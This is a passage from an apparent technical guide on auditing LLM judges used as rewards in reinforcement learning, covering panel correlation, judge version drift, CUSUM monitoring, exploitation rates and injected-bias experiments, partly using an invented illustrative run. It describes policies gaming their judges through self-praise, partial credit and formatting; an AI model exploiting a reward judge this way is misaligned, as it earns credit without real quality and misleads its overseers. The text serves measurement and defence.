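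In the invented audit, going from three panel judges to nine would add 10,800 scorings but, at a correlation of 0.44, only about 0.4 of an effective judge. The money would be better spent on extra prompts or human labels. A good way to choose the three judges is to run a small crossed pilot with many candidates, see how the result changes when each is left out, and compare the candidates with human labels where possible, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends.

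None of these studies trained a policy against the judges. In an audit of training, the correlation that matters most is the one between the panel and the training judge, because errors they share vanish from the gap between them. Suppose the panel's bias grows by a share s of the growth in the training judge's bias. The 0.14 gap in the invented run is then only part of the exploitation, and

real improvement = 0.20 − 0.14/(1 − s)

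If the panel shares none of the training judge's errors, the policy's improvement is 0.06. The improvement drops to 0.025 when s is 0.2 and to zero when s is 0.3, even though the panel's score went up. The training judge alone sets the reward, so nothing in training stops the policy from exploiting errors that the panel shares.

The size of s in a real run is unknown, but rubric judges share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge, made on *HealthBench*, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. Three language-model judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

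### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a panel of judges deserves more trust when its members agree with one another. Five LLM judges and three people scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages.

| What they scored | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
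|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The figures are correlations. In the first two rows, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as people's agreement among themselves. The judges were scoring consistently, but what they scored only partly matched what people were scoring. For the checkable requirements, the ratio was 88%. A panel of judges is therefore most reliable where an answer key or a simple test could often replace it.

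Averaging the judges did improve agreement with people. On acceptable language, a single judge's scores correlated at about 0.25 with the mean of two people's scores, and the average of all five judges at about 0.38. Mukherjee and colleagues project that an unlimited number of such judges would reach about 0.40, slightly below the 0.43 for one more person. The main loss therefore comes from relying on one or two judges. But the projection applies to fixed answers, and a policy under training can move towards responses on which judges and people disagree. A later section covers policies whose outputs mislead every judge.

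### Family preference in panels

Judges may also favour text from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments by having a judge from each of four families compare responses to 194 prompts, for all six pairings of the families and in both orders of presentation. On the same responses, each judge supported its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. In 18.5% of comparisons, the outcome differed between the balanced panel and a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two competing models. Mukherjee and colleagues found no such preference in the two families they could check, so the size of the preference evidently depends on the models and the task.

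If a judge's preference for the policy's family stayed constant, subtracting the score at step 0 would cancel it, but the preference may change during training. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave their own family's text about twice the probability per token, and that accounting for this familiarity removed 61% of the statistical effect. Training changes how a policy writes, and if its responses become less familiar to a related judge, that judge could favor them less for reasons unrelated to quality. The panel should therefore exclude the policy's family, much as Contreras barred judges from rating their own company's models. It should also exclude the training judge's family, though Kohli's correlations suggest that this adds only a little independence.

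### Blinding, resampling and repeated runs

The auditor should hide from every judge, human or model, which checkpoint produced each response. Human raters should see unlabelled responses from all the checkpoints in random order. A language-model judge should receive one response per request, with identical instructions and no step number or file name. The auditor should also score all six checkpoints together at the end, in mixed order, so that a change in a judge does not coincide with a change in the policy. Blinding cannot be perfect, because the responses themselves can reveal the checkpoint. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weaker judge, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length, and an attentive rater would soon learn to recognise the late ones.

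If the judges compare pairs of responses instead of scoring single responses, they need to see each pair in both orders. Awuni and colleagues' judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order changed, and one judge did so in 78.8%.

Each of the 300 prompts contributes 24 of the 7,200 scores, so the scores are not independent, and treating them as if they were can make the confidence interval far too narrow. To avoid this, the auditor can draw 300 prompts at random with replacement, keep all 24 scores for each prompt drawn, and recalculate the gap. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps form the interval.

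This interval accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs. Yang and colleagues' method removes some rubric criteria at random at each step. In one setting, they trained two versions twice each, one dropping criteria individually and the other dropping similar criteria together. Dropping criteria individually scored higher in the earlier pair of runs (26.2 to 25.1 on the stronger judge's scale) but lower in the later pair (23.1 to 25.9). One run is enough to test whether a particular policy exploited its judge, but a claim about a training recipe needs several runs with different random seeds. Three seeds would take 19,200 scorings, counting the shared step-0 responses once.

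The responses the judge scores highest matter most to training, but an ordinary sample may contain few of them. To include them, the policy writes eight responses per prompt at each checkpoint, and the training judge scores them all. The panel then scores one response picked at random and the one with the top score, which at most doubles the number of panel scorings, to 10,800. The averages should use only the random responses. The top responses will show a gap between the judge's scores and the panel's even at step 0, because picking high scores also picks responses the judge overrated by chance, so the auditor should look at how much that gap grows.

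### Keeping the reference out of selection

A developer who has the panel's scores will want to use them to choose the best checkpoint, decide when to stop the run or compare training recipes. Each of these uses selects for whatever the panel rewards, including its errors, so the reference becomes a second target for optimization.

Part of the damage comes from chance. Suppose six checkpoints are equally good and each panel average carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the six averages will be about 0.013 too high on average. Under the same assumptions, the highest of 120 checkpoints from 20 runs will be about 0.026 too high, which is a large part of the 0.06 that the panel confirmed in the invented run. Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes this error.

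New prompts do not correct the panel's biases. If a few of the 20 runs happened to learn a style that the panel overrates, selection will favour those runs, and the panel will overrate the style on any prompt. Choosing among 120 checkpoints applies much weaker pressure than 400 steps of training, but it also favours whatever the panel overrates.

The remedy is to use one set of judges for decisions during development and another for the audit, and to look at the audit scores only after choosing the final checkpoint. Because judges' errors correlate, the second set will be only partly independent of the first, so human labels and answer keys are the most important things to reserve for the audit. Stopping a run because the panel's score has started to fall is reasonable, but the final quality estimate then has to come from a different reference.

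Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to choose a checkpoint without a judge. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. Choosing a checkpoint this way leaves the panel free for the audit, but favours the checkpoint that best follows the rubric, even where the rubric is wrong.

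## Checking that the judge itself has not changed

Scoring all the checkpoints together at the end keeps a change in the judge from looking like a change in the policy, but it audits only the version of the judge in use at that time. If the host replaced the underlying model at step 200, halfway through the run, the policy spent the first half learning from a judge that was never audited, and the training curve combines scores on two different scales. To detect such a change, the auditor needs a fixed set of responses for the judge to score repeatedly during the run.

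### How testing programmes catch drifting raters

Exam boards face the same problem when they reuse an essay question, because the new raters may mark the answers more harshly than the old ones did. Boards usually check for this with trend scoring, in which the new raters also mark a sample of papers from the earlier sitting and the board compares each paper's two scores. *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections* (Li and Brown, 2013) did this for a large English-language test. To check individual raters during a sitting, boards often mix in papers that experts have already scored, as the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes. They can then retrain a rater whose scores differ from the experts', or rescore that rater's work.

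A rater's accuracy and use of the scale can drift, as well as their severity. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, simulated raters whose severity changed between early and late papers, raters who came to favour the middle or the ends of the scale, and raters whose accuracy changed with practice or fatigue. Their statistical method, a many-facet model explained in a later section, detected changes in severity and scale use well when the effects were at least moderate. It had a better than even chance of detecting practice and fatigue effects only when they were very large. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, found changes in accuracy and scale use among the raters of a 2002 English literature exam in the United States.

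A language model does not tire, and its weights stay fixed until somebody replaces them, so an AI judge is more likely to change suddenly than gradually. The exam boards' design still applies, but so does a problem with how they choose the old papers. Boards often pick equal numbers from each score level so that rare scores are well represented. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed that this can make scoring appear to drift when it has not changed.

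Suppose one response in five is good, and a judge passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, with fresh random errors each time. It passes 26% overall. An auditor picks 50 responses that it passed and 50 that it failed, and has the same judge score them again. Only about 39 of the 100 pass this time, because many of the 50 that passed before were bad responses that had passed by chance. The judge appears to have become harsher by 11 percentage points. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions and found far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of responses at each score level, but not when it matched the original distribution of scores. An easier remedy with an AI judge is to choose the responses by any rule, discard the scores used to choose them, and have the judge score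 them afresh for the baseline.

### Rescoring an anchor set

The developer first pins the judge's version, prompt and settings, as in the audit before training. For a model with downloadable weights, the developer keeps the file and records its hash, a short code that changes if the file does. For a hosted model, the developer requests a dated version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to another version. This guarantee is weaker because the provider still controls the weights and the software that runs them. One of Sunkavalli's twelve judges became unavailable partway through the study.

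The auditor next uses an anchor set, a fixed set of responses that the judge rescores at intervals. In the invented run, the auditor takes one step-0 response to each of 100 held-out prompts, has the judge score each response ten times before training, and averages the results. The repetition matters because every later check uses this baseline, and if it happens to be too low, the judge will seem more lenient at every check. During training, the judge rescores each anchor once every ten steps. The baseline and the 40 checks take 5,000 scorings, about 5% of the 102,400 that training requires.

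At each check, the auditor subtracts each anchor's baseline from its new score and tests whether the average difference is zero:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of anchors)

If the differences average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then 100 anchors give a standard error of 0.01 and a t of 3, which is strong evidence of a change. Using two separate samples of responses instead of paired scores would raise the standard error to about 0.035. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% level, the auditor needs about (2.8 × standard deviation / shift)² anchors, which is 31 for a shift of 0.05 and 196 for one of 0.02.

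The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, so forty independent tests would raise at least one false alarm 87% of the time. A common mistake is to ignore this and repeat a test on a moving window of recent scores at every new observation. When Li (2026) did this in *Who Drifted*, the test raised an alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which the judge never changed.

### The CUSUM chart

Factories solved the problem of repeated checks with control charts. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance. Let z be the mean difference at a check, divided by the standard error that an unchanged judge would produce. Starting from zero, the auditor updates a running total S:

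S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The constant k is an allowance for noise, usually half the size of the shift the auditor wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. The maximum stops S from falling so low during a long quiet period that it would mask a later shift. An alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, here 5.

| Check | z | Previous S + z − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
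| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 (alarm) |

No single z comes near 3, the usual limit for a chart that treats each check separately, but five moderately high values in a row are hard to explain by chance. The total was last zero at check 1, so the judge probably changed between the first two checks. The size of the shift is S divided by the number of checks since then, plus k, which is 5.9/5 + 0.5, or about 1.7 standard errors. The standard error is 0.01, so the judge has become about 0.017 more lenient. A second total, using −z, detects growing harshness.

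According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this pair of totals raises a false alarm about once in 465 checks, or roughly an 8% chance over 40 checks. It catches a shift of one standard error after about 10 checks on average, compared with 44 for the chart with a limit of 3. The simpler chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard errors (2.0 checks against 2.6), and many factories run both. Shifts that are larger in standard errors are found sooner, so an auditor who can run only a few checks should use more anchors. For example, using four times as many anchors turns a shift of two standard errors into one of four, which reduces the checks needed from about four to two.

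Testing programmes have adopted these charts as well. Lee and von Davier (2013), in *Monitoring Scale Scores over Time via Quality Control Charts*, tried them on altered data from 71 administrations of a language test, with adjustments for customary variation such as seasonal patterns. They charted the scores of successive groups of test takers, but in a training run the policy is supposed to change, so only the anchors' scores belong on the drift chart.

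Li proposes a different rule for repeated checks, which treats each rescored anchor as a bet that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows tenfold is at most 10%, however often the auditor checks. In simulations with a real change of model that raised average scores by at most 0.07, this rule caught the change in all 60 runs on one dataset, using 200 anchors. A close variant of the CUSUM caught it in only 8% of runs on the same data. Both rules compared randomly drawn anchors with an average for the whole set, so differences between anchors added noise. Comparing each anchor with its own baseline would remove that noise and might shrink the CUSUM's disadvantage, but nobody has tested this on judges.

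Li also shows the danger of checking too rarely. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 ordinary items, a simulated judge that became harsher led to the false conclusion that the product had got worse in 48 of 60 runs. The alarm on ordinary scores went off long before the anchors had provided enough evidence that the judge had changed. An auditor who sees a sudden jump in the training curve should rescore the whole anchor set immediately.

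### How far twelve judges differed

The best evidence on the size of these changes comes from Sunkavalli's audit of August 2026, whose main hypotheses and tests were fixed before data collection. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays by American pupils. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times. The study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

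On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below, a spread of 219 on a scale of 1,000. Each judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Constant offsets don't affect a correlation, so a developer who chose a judge by that figure wouldn't learn how severe it was. On the English essays, each marked by two trained people, the people's averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the highest and lowest judge averages differed by 15% to 33%.

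Of the five version changes, two made the judge more lenient (by 45 and 125 points) and three made it harsher (by 19, 71 and 133). Two successive upgrades of Claude Sonnet changed its severity in opposite directions, so a developer can't assume that newer models are stricter. The judge's agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement doesn't.

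In an analysis added after the study's registration, Sunkavalli tested how many anchor essays a monitor needs. Rescoring 20 essays with both versions of the judge and applying the paired test caught four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of trials. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. A monitor based on agreement with human scores was less efficient and could not measure the direction or size of a change in severity.

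The audit also divided the variation in scores into its sources, called variance components.

| Source of variation in the Brazilian scores | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay prompts | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judges' general severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judges' severity on particular prompts | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judges' reactions to particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
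| The same judge scoring the same essay again | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces only the last row. The bottom four rows together make up the error in a single score, measured against what an average judge would give. They sum to 9,641, and the square root gives a typical error of 98 points. Averaging ten scores cuts the last row to 188 and the typical error to 89 points. Unlimited repeats would still leave it at 88, because the judge's severity and its peculiar reactions to individual essays are the same every time. Nearly identical scores on every repeat show only that the judge is consistent. By the usual standard, nine of the twelve judges were consistent after a single scoring. Much of the variation between repeats came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

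The audit separately assessed accuracy by comparing the best judge's error with the disagreement between the two trained people on four sets of English essays. The judge's error was smaller than that disagreement on one set and larger on three. On the Brazilian essays, eleven of the twelve judges scored more harshly than the humans did, so averaging the judges' scores would still have given inaccurate results.

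Several smaller results affect how to set up a rubric judge. Rewording the rubric hardly changed the judges' order of severity in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed it a good deal in English (0.56). On two of the four English sets, the judges' offsets also varied with essay quality, favouring weak essays and penalising strong ones. When judges scored five criteria in one call, a general impression affected all five scores, an error known as halo. Using a separate call for each criterion roughly halved it. The planned comparison suggested that judges showed at least as much halo as trained people, but a later check on matched essays found no good evidence that they showed more. Correcting for severity did not detectably change which judges agreed best with people. Calibration against human scores (covered in a later section) removed most of the average offset but not the judges'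 disagreements about particular essays.

### Changes that the average does not show

If the judge became uniformly harsher or more lenient, the score curve would be distorted but GRPO's updates would hardly change. Training suffers when a new version of the judge ranks responses differently or stops distinguishing them, and either can happen with little change in the average score.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three open-weight models that scored machine-learning research proposals. They fixed the weights of each version, so changes in a host's software could not interfere. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and the order of the proposals changed somewhat more than repeated scoring by one version would explain. Gemma 4 differed from Gemma 3 by only 0.11 standard deviations on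 average in a broad pool of proposals, but this average hid two larger changes that largely cancelled. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific justification for each.

A judge like that would be nearly useless as a reward. If scores varied independently, all eight responses in a group would tie more than half the time, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. In many of the other groups, only one response would score differently from the rest, and GRPO would give it a full-strength update even though the difference might be an accident. The same model still distinguished between code review examples, and rewording the prompt partly restored its range of scores on proposals, so the anchors have to come from the task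 and prompt used in training.

Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls on anchors before any switch of judge. The auditor checks whether more than half the anchors get the same score, then whether the old and new versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's rankings agree across two runs. Correcting for a shift in the average is enough only if neither problem appears. Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing their data, but the rule then gave the matching diagnosis for two further pairs of hosted models. Their anchors included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, and on these Gemma's average shift was nearly three times as large as in the pool. A random sample of ordinary responses gives a better estimate of how a change affects the training curve.

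### Why stable anchors do not rule out exploitation

Suppose the anchors in the invented run average 0.50 at every check from step 0 to step 400. The way the judge scores step-0 responses has then almost certainly not changed, but the policy may still have exploited the judge. If the judge has always overrated responses that end by praising themselves, and only one of the 100 anchors does so, the anchors' average will stay at 0.50 while the policy learns to praise itself in every response. Li proves, for a monitored product, that nothing the product does can change the scores of frozen items.

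Old anchors can also miss drift. A new version of the judge may score short, plain answers the same but give higher scores than before to the long, heavily formatted ones that the policy writes by step 300. Judges handle unfamiliar responses differently. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges fine-tuned on responses from older, weaker models all did worse on responses from newer, stronger ones.

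The auditor should therefore add anchors during the run, such as 100 responses from step 200, and have the judge in use at that step score them to set their baseline. Suppose that baseline is 0.62, and the judge rescores both the earlier anchors and the new ones at step 400.

| Step-0 anchors | Step-200 anchors | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.62 | No sign of drift; exploitation remains possible |
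| 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.62 → 0.67 | The judge has become more lenient throughout |
| 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.69 | The judge has become more lenient towards the newer kind of response |

The step-0 anchors alone would not have revealed the drift in the last row. The later anchors can only reveal changes after step 200, so the step-0 anchors are still needed. The later anchors also don't detect exploitation. If the step-200 responses already contain self-praise, their baseline of 0.62 includes undeserved credit for it, and an unchanged judge will give that credit again.

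When a check does find drift, the developer can separate its effect from that of the policy if the old judge is still available. Both versions score the step-400 responses. If the new version gives them 0.70 and the old one 0.65, then

0.70 − 0.50 = (0.70 − 0.65) + (0.65 − 0.50)

In the first bracket only the judge changes, so 0.05 of the rise is drift. The 0.15 in the second bracket comes from changing only the responses, and may be improvement, exploitation or both.

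## Tracking unsupported credit across checkpoints

If the training judge has not changed, the auditor can use the scores from the six checkpoints to find when it began to give credit that the panel does not support. Suppose the invented run produced these averages.

| Step | Training judge | Panel | Gap | Unconfirmed share of the latest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | |
| 80 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 20% |
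| 160 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 40% |
| 240 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 75% |
| 320 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 133% |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 133% |

Over the whole run, 70% of the rise in the training judge's score has no matching rise in the panel's score. This unconfirmed share grows from 20% in the first 80 steps to more than 100% in the last 160, when the panel's score falls while the training judge's keeps rising. The figures for individual intervals are imprecise because, with 300 prompts, the change in one judge's average has a standard error of about 0.013. The panel's decline of 0.02 after step 240 is therefore only weak evidence that the responses got worse.

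### What the gap leaves out

The gap can grow because either judge's bias has changed. It is also a difference between two averages, so opposite errors cancel. Yang and colleagues use "overclaim" for the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the reference rejects. With "underclaim" for the reverse, and equal weights on all criteria,

gap = overclaim − underclaim

At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge credited 87.7% of the criteria and the stronger judge credited 48.7%. Overclaim was 41.5% and underclaim was 2.5%, so nearly all of the disagreement came from the training judge giving credit that the stronger judge did not. If both rates had been 20%, the two judges would have credited the same share of criteria while disagreeing on 40% of them.

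The gap also depends on how good the responses are. Suppose a judge always credits 20% of the unmet criteria and misses 10% of the met ones. When half the criteria are met, its gap to a perfect reference is 0.20 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.05. When 70% are met, the gap is −0.01. The gap therefore falls as the policy improves if the judge's error rates stay fixed, so when it stays flat despite real improvement, an error rate may be rising.

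### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues look at individual criteria instead of averages. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge credits it at the current checkpoint and did not credit it at the previous one, 25 steps earlier, for the same prompt. They count the new credit as incorrect if all three panel judges reject it. Then

exploitation rate = weight of the newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

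If the training judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. If even one panel judge accepts that criterion, the rate is zero. Mahmoud and colleagues call the measure a lower bound for this reason, though that assumes the three judges never all wrongly reject the same criterion.

Four training runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter policy and differed only in their prompts and training judge. Each run used either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, and either a weak or a strong judge. On the starting policy's responses, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of criteria in each field.

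| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. The larger policies earned higher panel scores, but the panel rejected a similar proportion of their new credits. Each setting had only one training run.

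As an outside check, the researchers tested both medical policies on 1,000 *HealthBench* conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. These scores imply that it lost 19% of its gain, although the paper's text gives 25%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and then stayed roughly level. The reversal is good evidence that the weak judge's later rewards did not improve the policy. But that policy still finished well above its starting score, even though the panel was rejecting almost two-thirds of its newest credits. The exploitation rate describes credit the judge has recently begun to give, so it can be high even when the policy is better overall than when training began.

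### How the judges gave wrong credit

To learn why the training judges had credited these criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 both sides' explanations for 53,447 cases of incorrect credit. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence about each case, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three symptoms, and the response names two |
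| Credit for something only implied | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a statement that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, and the response tells pregnant readers to ask a doctor |
| Credit for the right topic without the right claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks about one drug interaction, and the response discusses interactions in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies came to write more of the near misses that the judge had accepted from the start, and apparently did not discover a new trick halfway through. A developer might prevent many errors of the first kind by splitting compound criteria before training, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

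The classification instructions required GPT-5.4 to begin every answer by stating that the verifier had failed, so it could not report that the panel was wrong. They also required it to leave out all subject matter, which may have made the medical and science errors look more alike than they were.

### A placebo for the exploitation rate

Part of the exploitation rate comes from selecting newly credited criteria. When a judge wrongly credits a criterion at both checkpoints, the mistake doesn't count as new, but random mistakes usually occur at only one checkpoint. Newly credited criteria therefore contain an unusually large share of random errors, even if training has taught the policy nothing.

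Judges do make such errors. In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, one language model judged 82 response-criterion pairs twice and changed its verdict on 11 (13%). *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which had two judges repeatedly choose the better of two responses, found that about 14% of verdicts changed on a rerun. A judge that errs at random on 7% of criteria would disagree with itself on 13%, which is close to both results.

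Suppose a policy writes two responses to each prompt, with no training in between, and such a judge scores both. The responses differ slightly, so some criteria are met in only one of them.

| First response | Second response | Share of criteria | Newly credited in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | 30% | 2.0% |
| Unmet | Unmet | 50% | 3.3% |
| Unmet | Met | 10% | 8.6% |
| Met | Unmet | 10% | 0.05% |

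The judge newly credits 13.9% of the criteria. Newly credited but unmet criteria make up 3.3% of all criteria, so a perfect panel would report an exploitation rate of 24% (3.3/13.9). However, only 10% of all the judge's credits for the second response are wrong.

This background rate can also rise during training without any exploitation. Suppose that early in the run, 15% of criteria change from unmet to met between checkpoints, 10% change the other way, and 45% are unmet both times. The rate is then 17%. Once the policy stops improving and the figures return to those in the table, the rate rises to 24%, although the judge errs as often as before. The 26-point increase in the medical run is probably too large to explain this way, but that is less certain for the 12-point increase in the science run. The flat rates under the strong judge don't rule out this explanation, because those policies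 kept improving until near the end.

The starting levels are even harder to interpret. Judged against the panel's majority, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria on the starting policy's responses. If the majority credited about 30% of the criteria in each field, roughly 31% of the judge's medical credits and 44% of its science credits were already wrong. Much of the difference between the first readings of 39% and 63% probably reflects how inaccurate the judge was in each field before the policy was trained.

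Auditors can measure the background with a placebo, a comparison in which training can have had no effect:

1. At each checkpoint, have the policy write a second response to every held-out prompt.
2. Have the training judge score the second response. The panel doesn't need to see it.
3. Treat the second response as the "previous checkpoint" and the one already in the audit as the "current" one, and calculate the exploitation rate as usual.
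4. Compare the result with the ordinary rate for that checkpoint.

The invented run requires 1,800 extra scorings by the cheap judge. The panel has already scored the responses where the new credits appear.

Subtracting the counts is more informative than subtracting the rates. Suppose that between steps 160 and 240 the training judge newly credits 400 criteria of equal weight, and the panel rejects 180 of them, or 45%. The placebo at step 240 gives 300 newly credited criteria and 105 rejections, or 35%. The change in the policy then accounts for about 100 of the new credits, of which the panel rejects 75, or about 75%. The unadjusted rate of 45% understates the problem because it includes credits that come from ordinary variation between responses. If the policy has barely changed, however, both differences are small and noisy, so their ratio means little.

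Mahmoud and colleagues do not report a placebo, but they plot the change in the rate since the first checkpoint. This removes a constant background but not one that changes as learning slows. The unconfirmed shares at the start of this section avoid the selection effect because they use totals at each checkpoint rather than selecting criteria whose verdict changed.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

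Mahmoud and colleagues choose a checkpoint without a judge by using a measure they call the self-internalization gap, which can also serve as a warning sign during training. It uses the probability that the policy assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) to compare the policy's normal behaviour with its behaviour when it can see the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy wrote ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers calculated the average log-probability per token of each response, first with the rubric in place and then without it. Over all the responses,

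self-internalization gap = mean (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

Suppose the typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap narrows to −0.11. A gap of zero would mean the policy was equally likely to write these responses with or without the rubric. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

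The comparison makes sense only if the responses written with the rubric are good, and by the panel's scores they were. The starting medical policy scored 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without the rubric. During training with the weak judge, scores with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, so a decline in these responses did not cause the gap to narrow.

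Within each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97, but any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly. The turning points are better evidence. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing or began to widen in the middle of training, around when the panel's score peaked. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end. Longer responses do not explain the pattern, because responses grew more under the weak judge, where the narrowing stopped.

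For the medical policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap was narrowest at the same step where the panel's score peaked (250 and 200, respectively). For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap was narrowest at step 325, while the panel's score peaked at step 400. The exact stopping step matters little because the panel's score was nearly flat around its peak. For the smallest policy, it was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350. Across the three sizes, stopping at the narrowest gap lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 points from its peak on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's highest score.

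The signal can't show whether a policy has begun to exploit the judge or has learned all it can from the judge. A developer could calculate the signal at every checkpoint and pay for panel scores when it stops narrowing.

### Dating the onset with a known bias

Testing any of these methods properly requires runs in which somebody knows when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues could date it because they had added the bias themselves, in a training environment called CHERRL. One judge scored each response with the rubric, a second checked for the chosen feature, and the policy's reward was

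reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The experimenters measured quality by the rubric score alone, which they call the clean reward. The four features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the response itself, and a rigid three-part format. They added each feature to two tasks, the medical conversations of *HealthBench* and the instruction-following prompts of VerInstruct. In each of the eight resulting runs, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO.

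They used two measures together to date the onset of exploitation. The first is the average difference between the reward and the rubric score. Because the bonus is 0.5, a difference of 0.10 means that one response in five received it. The second is how common the feature is, as identified by fixed text-matching rules, among responses with a reward of at least 0.99. The second measure would be unreliable alone because a response with the bonus needs a rubric score of only 0.49 to enter that group, while a response without it needs 0.99. The first measure covers all responses, so it guards against that distortion.

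No single pair of thresholds is obviously right, so Wang, Hao and colleagues tried twelve combinations, with a difference of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and a prevalence of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. For each pair, the candidate onset was the first step at which the difference and the prevalence, both smoothed over five steps, passed their thresholds. The most frequent candidate became the reference onset, and the earliest and latest gave its range.

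The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two, it did not learn to add warm closings to the instruction-following responses or to use the rigid format in the medical ones. The experimenters suggest that it seldom wrote either in those settings, which would fit the exposure results from before training.

| Run | Odds ratio | Reference onset (range) | Best detector's estimate |
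|---|---|---|---|
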